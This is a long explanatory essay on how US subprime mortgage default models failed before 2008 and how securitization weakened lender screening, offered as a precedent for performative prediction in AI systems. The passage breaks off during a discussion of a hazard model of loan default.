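# Mortgage default models before 2008 as a precedent for AI systems that change their own data

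## What is a mortgage default model, and how can a prediction change what it predicts?

A mortgage default model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a home loan is to default, using facts the lender records when it makes the loan. In the United States in the early 2000s, lenders used these models to decide whom to lend to, rating agencies used them to grade securities built from the loans, and investors used them to decide what to pay for them. From 2007, borrowers defaulted far more often than the models had predicted, especially in the subprime market, which served people with poor credit histories. Falling house prices partly explain this. Another explanation is that using the predictions changed which loans lenders made, so a relationship estimated on earlier loans no longer held for the new ones. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem performative prediction,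 and it can arise for any AI system whose output changes the data it later receives.

### From recorded facts to a probability

The best-known input to a mortgage default model is the credit score. In the United States this is usually the FICO score, which credit bureaus compute with software from the Fair Isaac Corporation. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes it as a ranking of people by their chance of a negative credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, within two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The score does not include income or assets. Lenders used it for consumer credit before they used it for mortgages, and *From new deal institutions to capital markets* traces that change.

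The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A $170,000 loan on a $200,000 house has a ratio of 85 percent. A borrower with a high ratio has little of her own money in the house, and probably has little elsewhere. Documentation describes how much the borrower proved about her finances. A borrower with full documentation has verified her income and assets. One with limited documentation has given some information about her assets but none about her income. Some borrowers gave no information about either.

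Loan type matters because it determines what the borrower will owe each month. The typical subprime loan was a "2/28", with a low fixed interest rate for two years and a floating rate for the remaining 28. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of a $225,000 loan of this type. The payment starts at about $1,701 a month and is 26 percent higher by month 31, even if market interest rates have not changed.

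The output is a single number between zero and one, and it means nothing until somebody defines default. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, count a loan as a default if, within 24 months of the loan being made, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind, goes bankrupt or enters foreclosure, or the lender writes the loan off. They call logistic regression the "traditional workhorse" for turning the inputs into that number. Its formula is short:

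Pr(default) = exp(Xβ) / (1 + exp(Xβ))

Here X is the list of recorded facts about a loan and β is a list of weights, one for each fact. The model multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results. The rest of the formula converts the sum, which could be any number, into a probability. A sum of −3 gives a default probability of about 5 percent, −2 gives 12 percent and −1 gives 27 percent. To find the weights, an analyst has a computer search for those that make the known outcomes of a large set of old loans most probable. The weights therefore summarize how recorded facts and defaults were correlated among past loans, but they do not explain why anyone defaulted.

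### One loan of 2005

This example uses an invented borrower based on the averages that Ashcraft and Schuermann report for securitized subprime loans made in 2005. Her credit score is 627, and her loans total 85 percent of the value of her house. She takes a 2/28, as did two thirds of that year's borrowers. About 58 percent of all borrowers that year had full documentation, but she states an income that nobody checks. Her loan belongs to the 2005 vintage, which is all the loans originated that year.

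Her broker sends the application to New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender, through an automated system named FastQual. According to National Mortgage News' *New Century unveils 12 second web loan*, the company said that FastQual would reply within 12 seconds with every loan product the borrower qualified for. This is the first point at which a model affects the loan, because whatever rules FastQual applied, its inputs included a credit score, which is itself a statistical prediction. Ashcraft and Schuermann call FastQual the backbone of New Century's growth, which averaged 59 percent a year from 2000 to 2004.

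Her signature completes the origination, the process of making a loan, which includes deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. New Century does not plan to keep the loan. Through securitization, lenders sell pools of loans to investors, so the originator no longer bears most of the default risk. In 2005, issuers sold subprime securities equal to 74 percent of the value of new subprime loans, up from 46 percent in 2001. In one 2006 deal, a Goldman Sachs subsidiary bought 3,949 New Century loans worth $881 million and passed them to a trust, which paid for them by selling securities in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the tranches above it lose nothing until the lowest is wiped out.

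The rating agency also uses a model, to decide how thick the cushion must be. It estimates how likely each loan is to end in foreclosure and how much money would be lost, using recorded facts much like those above, and adjusts for the originator's track record and the local economy. It then simulates many possible economic futures to get a range of losses for the whole pool. A tranche gets the top rating if losses would exceed the cushion beneath it in only a very small share of those futures. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that most agencies claimed to rely in part on data about individual loans from 1992 to 2000, so our borrower's loan was judged partly by how loans had performed at least five years earlier.

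Each fact recorded about a loan affected how much it cost to fund. For one sample pool of borrowers with good credit, Moody's required a cushion of 3.17 percent for its top rating. Loan-to-value ratios five points higher raised the requirement to 4.28 percent, credit scores 20 points lower raised it to 3.42 percent, and weaker documentation raised it to 3.35 percent. A larger cushion leaves fewer top-rated securities to sell, which makes the loans more expensive to fund.

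Human judgment also went into these numbers. Moody's began to develop a rating model called M3 Subprime in 2005. The man who led the work told staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) that Moody's first estimated the model's parameters from historical data, then adjusted them until the predicted losses matched its mortgage analysts' views. When such a model's predictions are wrong, the error may come from the data, the analysts or both.

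Third, default models affected the price investors paid. Rajan and colleagues note that subprime securities were valued using a statistical model of defaults, such as the LEVELS model of the rating agency Standard & Poor's. Many investors saw only the resulting rating. Their mandates limited which ratings they could buy, and as Ashcraft and Schuermann observe, they could not judge how well the agencies' models worked.

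Investors received only hard information, meaning facts about a borrower that a third party can record and verify, such as a credit score. Soft information is what a lender can learn about a borrower or property but cannot document or prove to an investor. For example, a loan officer might gather that the borrower's job is in danger, or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, the price of a loan can depend only on its interest rate and its hard information, because the investor cannot confirm anything else. A borrower's income is hard information if a tax return documents it, but otherwise it is only her claim. The share of securitized subprime loans with full documentation fell from 73 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2005.

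### Two ways for the data to change

Deployment is the use of a model's predictions in real decisions, rather than in tests on stored data. A deployed model may receive data unlike the data its builders used to fit it. This difference is called distribution shift, and its forms cause very different damage.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 620 and a loan-to-value ratio of 90 percent default, and that the model has this right. Many more people of this sort now apply, and lenders fill their pools with them. The pools become riskier, but the model can see that, because the risk shows in the recorded facts. Some of what happened in subprime lending was of this kind: the average ratio of total loans to house value rose from 79 percent in 1999 to 85 percent in 2005, and the share of 2/28 loans from 31 to 67 percent. (A model can still do badly here if its data held very few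 such loans.)

Now suppose that 20 in 100 of these borrowers default, with the same scores and ratios as before. The weights are then wrong, and reading the loan files more carefully would not reveal the error. This can happen even if the same people apply, because default models learn only from loans that lenders made. If a lender used to reject the weaker of two applicants whose files looked identical, and later lends to both, the default rate for that kind of file goes up.

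Either change can start outside the model, since a recession puts people out of work whether or not banks use default models. Kiefer and Mayock show how much lucky timing mattered. Borrowers who took out loans in 2004 and 2005 saw home values rise and unemployment fall over the next two years, while those who borrowed from 2006 to 2008 saw home values fall sharply and unemployment rise.

The model's own use can also cause the shift. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives an example from lending. A bank's prediction about a client's creditworthiness sets her interest rate, and the interest rate changes her finances. A client the bank rates as risky pays more each month and may default as a result. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described, and he concluded that such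 forecasting could not work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this causal influence of a prediction on its target "performativity". They note that data change over time for many reasons and that their theory concerns only the effect of deploying a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too broad, since a prediction changes nothing if nobody acts on it.

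In the mortgage case, outside causes are hard to separate from the models' own effects. The models may have affected even house prices, which look like an outside cause. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that rating agencies asked for smaller cushions against losses when housing was doing well, which made credit cheaper and may have pushed prices up further. They found it difficult to say how much this had mattered during the boom.

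### Why past data cannot reveal the model's own effect

Analysts usually check a model by fitting it to one set of loans, the training data, and then comparing its predictions for a separate set with what happened to those loans. This can detect a model that has merely memorized its training data, but not one that will change what people do.

Suppose a city fits a traffic model to eleven months of records and tests it on the twelfth. The model correctly predicts a jam on the bridge at eight on weekday mornings. The city then sends the forecast to every driver's phone. On Monday, drivers believe the forecast and take the tunnel, so the bridge is half empty at eight and the forecast is wrong. Ten more years of records would not have helped, because no driver had seen a forecast on any of the days recorded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and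 Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can have one. A test on held-back data measures how accurate a model's predictions are while they are private, but deployment makes them public.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that traffic forecasters have plenty of historical data, from which a model could probably learn how long the alternative route will take when the main road is blocked. This is a fair objection to the example if the data include people reacting to something similar, such as a radio warning about the bridge. But past data cannot help with a reaction that has not happened yet, and a mortgage lender would wait much longer than a traffic forecaster to see one. If default is defined over 24 months, the record for loans made in 2005 was not complete until the end of 2007.

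Testing a model on later loans is stricter than testing it on held-out loans from the same years, but a model that passes can still fail on loans made later still. Rajan and colleagues fitted a model for low-documentation loans on the early part of their data and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged roughly zero. Yet when they fitted a model on loans from 1997 to 2000, it predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onward. Such tests can show that something changed but not what caused the change, and Kiefer and Mayock found large errors even for loans made after 2008, when the private securitization boom was over.

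People who cite the mortgage crisis as a warning about prediction often fail to separate three claims: that the models failed, that lending behaviour changed, and that the use of the models caused the change. A fall in house prices could have made the models fail even if lending had stayed the same. Lenders could also have become careless because they were selling their loans, whether or not anyone used a default model. Rajan and colleagues argue that the models failed partly because lending changed, and they attribute that change to securitization. The claim that the use of the models caused the change needs separate evidence.

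## Why would lenders make different loans once investors judged them by recorded facts?

A lender that keeps a loan for 30 years bears the loss if the borrower stops paying, so it has a reason to find out things about her that are not in her file. That reason is much weaker if the lender will sell the loan next month to an investor who sees only the file. Rajan and colleagues built a theoretical model of this in a working paper of January 2009, and the *Journal of Financial Economics* published a revised version in 2015. In the model, lending gets worse even though nobody is deceived. The model also implies a pattern in interest rates, which the researchers looked for in ten years of subprime loans.

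### What the lender pays to know

There is one lender, a large number of borrowers, and a competitive market of investors. Every borrower wants a loan of the same size, due on a single later date, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. If a borrower repays with probability θ, a $1 loan to her at interest rate r earns a lender that keeps it, on average,

v(r) = θ(1 + r) − 1

Borrowers come in three types, called high, low and bad, in falling order of θ. High types have other offers and turn down any rate above r₁. Low types will pay up to a higher rate, r₂. The lender makes money on high types at r₁ and on low types at r₂. Bad types accept any loan they can get, but the lender loses money on them at every rate because they could not pay a rate high enough to cover the risk.

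The lender cannot see a borrower's type, but it gets the hard information for free and uses it to classify her file as strong, middling or weak. It offers r₁ on a strong file and refuses a weak one. Middling files are more difficult to price because all three types can have one. If the lender has to choose a single rate for all middling files, its best choice is r₂, which the high types reject and the bad types accept.

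For a cost c, such as a loan officer's time for an interview, the lender can also collect soft information. With this the lender can offer r₁ to the high types, who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and refuse the bad ones. If the soft information reveals the type perfectly, a lender that keeps its loans should pay for it whenever

c ≤ μₕvₕ(r₁) − μᵦvᵦ(r₂)

where μₕ and μᵦ are the shares of high and bad types among applicants with middling files. The first term is the profit on the high types the lender wins. The second is the loss it avoids on the bad types (vᵦ is negative, so subtracting it adds to the total). Rajan and colleagues assume that c is low enough for this to hold, but too high for the lender to bother when a file is strong or weak. That seems reasonable, as an interview is unlikely to change the decision on an applicant with an excellent score and a large down payment.

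Now let the lender sell a share α of its loans. Investors pick the loans at random from those on offer, which the authors describe as common practice in the mortgage market, so any given loan has a chance α of being sold. An investor sees the file x and the interest rate r, and pays a price P(x, r). If the lender knows that a borrower will repay with probability θ, its expected profit on her loan is

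(1 − α)[θ(1 + r) − 1] + α[P(x, r) − 1]

The borrower's true quality, θ, appears only in the first bracket. If the lender sells nothing, its profit depends entirely on θ. If it sells everything, θ drops out, and two borrowers with the same file and the same rate bring in the same money, so the lender gains nothing by spending money to tell them apart.

In an equilibrium, neither the lender nor the investors would gain by acting differently. Rajan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which the lender screens its middling applicants exists only if α is at or below a certain level, and that one in which the lender relies on files alone exists only if α is at or above a certain level.

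### A thousand applicants with the same file

An invented example, simpler than the authors' theory, shows what this does to a default model. It has one interest rate and two kinds of borrower. A lender receives 1,000 applications with identical recorded facts. Of the applicants, 800 each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting and 200 each have a 40 percent chance.

A lender that screens identifies and refuses 150 of the 200 risky applicants, so it makes 850 loans. It can expect 40 defaults among the 800 safer borrowers and 20 among the 50 risky ones it missed, for a total of 60, or 7.1 percent of its loans. A lender that does not screen makes all 1,000 loans. It can expect 40 defaults among the safer borrowers and 80 among the risky ones, for a total of 120, or 12 percent.

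An analyst who fits a default model to the first pool will get a default probability of 7.1 percent for this kind of file, which is correct for that pool. The same model predicts 71 defaults in the second pool, but 120 occur. It misses about 41 percent of them even though the recorded inputs are the same. The data don't show whether a loan officer called the employer, which happened for every loan in the first pool and none in the second.

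The example leaves out the loss of good borrowers, which makes the pool worse still. In Rajan and colleagues' theory, a lender that stops screening also stops offering the lower rate to the best of its middling applicants, who then borrow elsewhere or not at all.

### Why investors who see this coming cannot stop it

Suppose each loan in the example is for $100 at 20 percent interest, and screening costs $2 per applicant. A lender that keeps its loans earns an average of $14 on each safer borrower and loses an average of $28 on each risky one. Screening therefore costs the lender $2,000 and saves it $4,200 by letting it refuse 150 risky applicants.

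If the lender sells all its loans instead, its profit depends on whether investors think it has screened borrowers. If they do, they will pay $111.53 per loan, which is the $120 due multiplied by the 92.9 percent of borrowers who repay. Otherwise, they will pay $105.60. The lender's total profit in each case is as follows.

| | Lender keeps all loans | Lender sells all loans, investors believe it screened | Lender sells all loans, investors believe it did not |
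|---|---|---|---|
| Lender screens | $7,800 | $7,800 | $2,760 |
| Lender does not screen | $5,600 | $11,529 | $5,600 |

A lender that sells its loans does better without screening, whatever investors believe. If investors trust it to screen, each of the 150 applicants it should refuse is worth $11.53 to the lender, because investors will pay the same for those loans as for any others. If investors don't trust it, screening would still cost $2,000 and leave it with fewer loans to sell. Investors can work this out, so they assume the lender hasn't screened and pay $105.60. They break even at that price, but the lender still has no reason to screen. Investors would pay more for screened loans if they could identify them, but they can't rely on the lender's word, because a lender that hadn't screened would also claim that it had.

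In this theory the lender itself bears the cost, which is odd if you think of the subprime boom as lenders cheating investors. The lender makes $5,600, but would have made $7,800 if it could have committed to screening and investors had believed it. In *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan press release about the research, Uday Rajan emphasizes information, saying that the same hard data "can mean something very different" with and without securitization.

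Most lenders sold some loans and kept others. In the example, a lender that investors trust will keep screening until it sells about 37 percent of its loans. Above about 44 percent, not screening is the stable outcome. Between those limits, the lender would stop screening if investors trusted it and start again if they didn't, so neither trust nor distrust can last. If screening cost $1 per applicant instead of $2, the limits would rise to about 54 and 63 percent. These figures depend on invented numbers, but they show that lending standards can change quite suddenly while the share of loans sold rises gradually. Lenders with different costs would cross their limits in different years, and for a similar reason Rajan and colleagues expect the market as a whole to change steadily.

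How well the possible remedies work depends on how loans are sold. One is to make lenders keep some of the loans they make, but this doesn't solve the problem if they can choose which ones. Rajan and colleagues consider a lender that keeps the best of its middling loans and sells the rest. They find that it still lends to people it knows are bad risks, because it can sell those loans too. Giving buyers the right to return loans would help more, but Rajan and colleagues report that buyers typically had this right only if the borrower defaulted within three months. That catches the very worst loans but misses those that default when the interest rate resets after two years.

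Reputation might also help, since a lender that returns to the same investors every year has something to lose. The model leaves this out because it has only one round of lending, but the authors mention research in which repeated dealing reduces a similar problem. *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (2019) has a later model in which banks also know more than investors, but some of that information can still reach investors through two channels, one of which works because retaining loans is costly for a bank. The result that foresight cannot restore screening therefore holds for outright sales between parties who may never meet again, and it weakens as a lender keeps more risk or has more to lose from a bad reputation.

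The theory takes the share of loans sold as given. Rajan and colleagues accept that lenders and investors actually chose this share, but argue that modelling the choice would not change their predictions. They also give reasons for investors' growing demand that were unrelated to loan officers. For example, the US Treasury issued no new 30-year bonds between August 2001 and February 2006, so investors who wanted long-term assets had to look for other ones.

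The theory does not include a statistical default model. Its investors work out the correct price by reasoning about what the lender will do. Lending changes because investors pay according to recorded facts alone, which they could do with a default model, a rating or a simple rule about credit scores. The theory cannot show whether default models made it possible to sell so many loans on these terms.

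In the theory, investors are never surprised, because they know how much lenders screen. They could be surprised only if they applied the 7.1 percent from the old pool to the new one. Actual investors may have been less alert. Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of foresight in the cushions that protected top-rated securities built from 2005 and 2006 loans. If the default model's errors had been foreseen, the pools where it later proved most wrong should have had thicker cushions, but the relationship was weak at best.

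### What happened to interest rates

Outsiders cannot observe a lender's soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for traces of it in the rates that borrowers paid. A lender that uses soft information will charge different rates to people with similar files, which a lender that reads only the files has no reason to do. As lenders sold more of their loans, rates should therefore have followed the recorded facts more closely. Rates should also have become more similar among borrowers with the same credit score, especially a low score, since soft information adds little to a strong file.

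The 2009 working paper tested this on securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. The sample grew from 24,067 loans in 1997 to 793,725 in 2005. From 1997 to 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. These figures and those that follow are from that paper.

They fitted a separate linear formula for each year to predict a loan's interest rate from the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The formula's R² is the share of the variation in rates that it accounts for. With an R² of 100 percent, the formula would predict every loan's rate exactly.

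| Year of loan | R² | Change in rate with a score 100 points higher | Change in rate with a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3% | −0.4 points | +0.30 points |
| 2000 | 14% | −1.0 points | +0.35 points |
| 2003 | 32% | −1.2 points | +0.79 points |
| 2006 | 50% | −1.1 points | +1.15 points |

In 1997 the two facts accounted for almost none of the differences in what borrowers paid, but by 2006 they accounted for half. The result does not depend much on the exact formula. When Rajan and colleagues added documentation and loan type, the R² rose from about 5 percent to about 57 percent over the same years. Adding the yield on ten-year government bonds, to allow for changes in market interest rates, did not change the result.

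The effect of the credit score on the interest rate grew until 2001 and then stayed about the same. Over the next five years, R² rose from 20 percent to 50, and the effect of the loan-to-value ratio tripled. The later rise in R² therefore reflects lenders relying more on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and less on whatever they had been using besides that ratio and the score. So the table does not quite support the common description of this change as lenders coming to rely on credit scores.

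The information lenders had been using beyond the recorded facts may not have been worth much. Soft information could make rates differ between borrowers with the same file, but so could haggling, a broker's markup or carelessness. If rates in 1997 varied mostly for these other reasons, their later uniformity was an improvement, and lenders had lost nothing that would help them predict default. R² cannot distinguish variation caused by soft information from variation caused by the rest.

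The 2015 version has a better test, in which Rajan and colleagues show that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. If lenders had merely stopped setting rates haphazardly, the rate should have become a better predictor. This is the most persuasive of the interest-rate findings, although a fall in house prices would also weaken the link between the rate and default, because lenders could not have charged for a fall they did not expect.

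The published abstract also describes the missing information more broadly, as variables that lenders did not report to investors. In the working paper, it is information that nobody can verify. The difference affects what could have been done about it, because investors can demand a document that a lender has not passed on, but they cannot demand to see a loan officer's doubt about the applicant's job.

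In the other test, Rajan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of interest rates at each credit score in each year, then measured how quickly it shrank. At scores from 500 to 599 it fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent of its average level. At scores of 600 and above it fell by about 0.05 points a year, or 2.5 percent. The spread narrowed much faster at low scores, as the theory implies.

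The detailed results fit the theory less neatly. The spread of rates narrowed fastest at scores from 500 to 579, by between 0.13 and 0.21 points a year, and slowest at scores from 630 to 649, by 0.023 points. At scores in the 730s, it narrowed by 0.10 points. The theory doesn't explain why the spread shrank four times as fast for borrowers in the 730s as for those in the 630s, whose files are weaker. The average score in the sample was between 636 and 639 in every year from 2003 on, so the evidence from the spread of rates is weakest for the typical loan.

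In all of these tests, the authors could not check whether lenders that sold more of their loans also changed their pricing more, because they did not know what share each lender sold. They had only market-wide trends in rates and securitization over the same ten years, when much else about subprime lending also changed. The data also contain only loans that lenders sold. This does no harm in the theory, because investors pick loans at random. But if lenders in 1997 chose carefully which loans to sell, the early loans in the sample are a poor guide to how lenders treated borrowers in general.

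### Other explanations for the same pattern

Lenders standardized their contracts in these years, partly so that investors could understand what they were buying, and this might also have made interest rates more uniform. Rajan and colleagues reply that standardization would not explain why rates converged faster at low scores, unless lenders had already standardized their high-score loans by 1997. That is quite possible, so they also measured how much other terms varied at each score in each year, including loan-to-value ratios, adjustable rates and penalties for early repayment, and controlled for that variation. Rates still converged faster at low scores. This is a good answer, but it accounts only for contract terms recorded in the data.

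Cheaper funding is a more serious alternative explanation. Securitization lowered lenders' cost of capital, which can make lending to a borrower who used to be too risky profitable. A lender could then make worse loans at every credit score while screening as carefully as ever. The authors reply that such a lender would still charge riskier customers more, so interest rates among borrowers with the same score should have spread out, but they converged. This is their strongest reply because the two explanations imply opposite changes in rates, and the data favour theirs.

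The extra interest that lenders charged for a higher loan-to-value ratio almost quadrupled between 1997 and 2006. This is evidence against the version of the cheap-money explanation in which investors had stopped caring much about risk of any kind, because lenders would then have charged less for the risks they recorded too. Lenders seem to have priced recorded risk more heavily while they neglected the rest, as one would expect from the theory.

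Credit scores may also have become more accurate as the bureaus gathered more data on subprime borrowers, and lenders may therefore have been right to rely on them. Rajan and colleagues answer that better scores would not make a default model's errors grow, as the errors in their own forecasts did. That is a fair reply, but the interest-rate evidence in the working paper does not by itself rule out better scores. The finding in the published version is stronger evidence against them, since rates based on better scores should predict default better.

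Bank mergers could have had a similar effect to securitization. A loan officer in a large bank has trouble passing on a hunch to a distant head office, just as a lender does with an investor, so large banks tend to rely on hard information even for loans they keep. The study's results held when it excluded every bank that had merged during the period. However, this test doesn't rule out an effect of size, because a lender can also become large without merging. New Century, for example, grew fast and gave near-instant replies, so it had little use for a loan officer's hunches whether or not it sold the loan.

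The last rival explanation is that borrowers learned to inflate their credit scores. A score of 620 in 2006 would then have meant a weaker borrower than the same score in 1998, even if lenders had not changed their behavior. Rajan and colleagues point out that this would explain their results only if manipulation increased along with securitization and was most common among borrowers with low scores and little documentation. They tested it with a second set of loans, whose servicers kept recording each borrower's score after the loan was made. An inflated score should soon fall back. Scores fell within six months or a year more often among borrowers with high scores, and equally often at all levels of documentation.

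This test is weaker than it looks. An unusually high score is likely to fall somewhat afterwards, just as a golfer who has an exceptional round will probably do worse the next day. We should therefore expect more falls among high scorers even if manipulation was concentrated among low scorers. The paper also omits the details of the test, which makes it hard to assess.

Their second defence is that a careful lender could have spotted an inflated score by reading through the credit report, so a lender that missed one had failed to collect soft information. They say the same about inflated appraisals. This describes bad lending reasonably well, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost anything a lender overlooked can count as soft information once the loan has gone bad.

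Manipulation of credit scores would also blur the distinction between changes in borrowers' behaviour and changes in lenders' behaviour, which matters for the comparison with AI systems. A borrower inflates her credit score because lenders use it to make decisions. If manipulation had been widespread, it would have been a clear case of people changing their behaviour in response to a predictive model, whatever lenders did with their loans afterwards. In the explanation Rajan and colleagues prefer, lenders rather than borrowers change their behaviour.

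## How badly did the models miss, and how much of the miss was due to house prices?

If lenders stop screening borrowers once they can sell their loans, a default model fitted on older loans should predict too few defaults among newer ones. The errors should be largest for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation, because lenders' own inquiries used to matter most for them. In a 2009 working paper, Rajan and colleagues tested this with their own default model, similar in approach to Standard & Poor's LEVELS model, and found errors of this kind. But the errors were largest for loans made just before house prices fell, and falling prices would also harm weak borrowers most. The dispute is therefore about how much of the error remains after accounting for house prices.

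### A model from the late 1990s, applied to the boom

"The Failure of Models That Predict Failure" fitted a logistic regression on subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still sold a fairly low share of their loans. The inputs were the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, whether the rate was fixed, adjustable or a mixture, and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment. Loans with full and low documentation had separate weights. The paper then used these weights, without refitting them, to predict how many borrowers who took out loans in each year from 2001 to 2006 would default within 24 months.

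The model predicted too few defaults in all six vintages, and the error grew as securitization did. Among 2004 loans, 13.9 percent defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6.1 percent. The difference, 7.8 percentage points, is more than half of that vintage's defaults. The error was 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. The 2006 figure is probably too low, because the model predicted defaults over 24 months, but the data end in May 2008, before loans made in the second half of 2006 were 24 months old.

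The model also became worse at telling good loans from bad ones. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well predicted probabilities account for which borrowers default, fell from 7 percent for the loans used to fit the model to about 3 percent for 2001 loans and 1 percent for 2006 loans. Scaling up every prediction can correct a model that underestimates all default risks by the same proportion, but it would not have helped investors much here because the model had lost most of its already limited ability to rank borrowers.

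Among low-documentation loans from 1997 to 2000, the model associated a higher loan-to-value ratio with slightly fewer defaults, other things being equal. This is odd, because a smaller down payment does not make a borrower safer. Rajan and colleagues suggest that the interest rate already captured part of the risk, and that lenders had looked especially hard at people who offered neither documents nor much of a down payment. If lenders did look harder, the model's weight on loan-to-value ratio reflected their caution as well as the borrowers' quality. Anyone who used that weight after lenders became less careful would underestimate the risk of these loans.

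The errors followed the pattern the theory implies. For 2006 loans, errors were about a third smaller for a credit score 70 points higher. Errors were also modestly larger at higher loan-to-value ratios, by about 9 percent for every ten percentage points.

As a placebo test, the researchers applied the same method using only years of low securitization. The errors for low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000 averaged about zero and had no clear relation to credit scores or loan-to-value ratios. For loans with full documentation, the average error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. So a default model does not always fail on new loans. But the placebo test cannot identify what went wrong later, because both house price changes and the number of loans lenders sold were different in 2006 than in the late 1990s.

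Comparing loans by documentation comes closer to isolating the effect of house prices. Full documentation leaves a lender less to find out about a borrower. Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models for full-documentation and low-documentation loans and refitted them each year. The two groups had similar errors for 2001 and 2002 loans, but from 2003 on the errors were substantially larger for low-documentation loans. Geography does not explain the difference. Of the zip codes with the most loans of each kind, 82 percent were on both lists, so both groups faced similar changes in local prices and employment.

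The comparison still assumes that a downturn would affect both groups equally, which is doubtful because many people who could not document their income were self-employed or had irregular earnings, and a downturn may hit them harder. In a further test, whose details the paper omits, the errors for 2005 and 2006 remained larger for low-documentation loans after the researchers allowed for house prices. Standard & Poor's later reached a similar view of these loans. In November 2007 it raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 percent and reduced the role of the credit score in its model. By then, though, the defaults were already visible, and the agency would have had to raise its predictions whatever had caused the defaults.

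Loans made between 2001 and 2004 provide the best evidence that house prices alone don't explain the miss. The national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so these borrowers did not face a national fall in prices during their first two years. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, homes bought with mortgages in 2004 were in counties where prices rose by an average of 21 percent over the next two years. Yet the frozen model missed more than half of the defaults on loans made that year.

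When house prices are rising, borrowers who can't make their payments could sell the house and repay the loan. Rajan and colleagues offer two reasons why some default instead. More than 70 percent of the loans in their sample carried a penalty for early repayment, which made selling expensive. Some borrowers had also taken out further loans against the house, so they had less equity than the records showed.

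### What perfect knowledge of house prices would have fixed

A real investor in 2006 would have updated the weights from 2000, so Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all the earlier vintages. They also gave one version of the refitted model the percentage change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no investor could have known in advance. The table gives the average remaining error in percentage points.

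| Version of the model | Error for 2005 loans | Error for 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed at their 1997–2000 values | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted and given future house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed about two fifths of the error, but even this overstates what anyone could have achieved at the time, because the refitted model for 2005 loans used the two-year record of the 2004 loans, which was not complete until the end of 2006.

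Knowing future house prices removed about 40 percent of the remaining error for 2005 loans and 60 percent for 2006 loans, so roughly half of it was left. For loans made from 2001 to 2004, knowing future prices made little difference, and for 2002 and 2003 it made the errors slightly larger.

The last row of the table could overstate the damage done by changed lending. A statewide average hides the worst local price falls. More importantly, the model had to learn how borrowers respond to price changes from vintages for which prices had mostly risen. A borrower in trouble can sell after a rise of either 10 or 20 percent, so the difference hardly matters to her, but a fall of 5 percent instead of a rise of 5 percent can wipe out everything she put into the house. A model fitted to data with few price falls may therefore badly underestimate their effect, even if it is given the exact size of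 the next one.

The last row could also be too low. By 2004 lenders were already selling most of their subprime loans, so a model refitted on those loans had partly adjusted to any decline in screening. And Rajan and colleagues think it plausible that securitization and falling prices made each other's effects worse, but their test does not separate these effects.

An and co-authors (2012) also found a large miss, using different loans. They fitted a model on fixed-rate subprime loans made in 2003 and applied it to subprime loans made in 2006. According to Kiefer and Mayock's summary, it predicted roughly 40 percent too few defaults. But house prices had risen for the 2003 borrowers, so this model was also fitted on little data from falling prices, and changes in lending may not explain all of its error.

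### The case for house prices

According to Gerardi and co-authors (2008), the default models were not badly wrong. As Rajan and colleagues summarize the paper, it was possible to predict before the crisis how strongly foreclosures would respond to house prices, but analysts' reports suggest that people in the market thought a fall in prices unlikely. On this account, the forecasts failed because they assumed the wrong house prices, and better screening by lenders would not have made them accurate.

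Rajan and colleagues reply that the models failed in vintage after vintage, and especially for borrowers with low scores and little documentation, whereas house prices presumably fell for everyone. The failures from 2001 to 2004 support them. Their point about borrowers is weaker, because the same fall in prices harms some borrowers more than others. A 15 percent fall wipes out the equity of someone who put down 5 percent, but not of someone who put down 30 percent.

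*An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default* (Palmer, 2023) gives the fullest estimate of how house prices affected defaults. Palmer studied subprime loans made from 2003 to 2007. About 5 percent of the 2003 loans defaulted within two years, compared with about 20 percent of those from 2006 and 2007. Many people took this as proof that lending standards had collapsed. Palmer asked how each group of loans would have performed if it had faced the other's house prices.

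The year of the loan matters because borrowers usually default only when they can't make the payments and also owe more than the house is worth. A borrower who loses her job can sell the house and repay the loan if it is worth more than she owes. If it is worth less, the sale won't cover the debt. Someone who borrowed in 2003 had built up equity from several years of rising prices before the fall. Someone who borrowed in 2006 had no such gain, even if she was just as careful and her lender had checked her just as thoroughly.

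Palmer used a hazard model, which gives the chance that a borrower defaults in a particular month if she has not done so already:

λ(X, t) = exp(Xβ) × λ₀(t)

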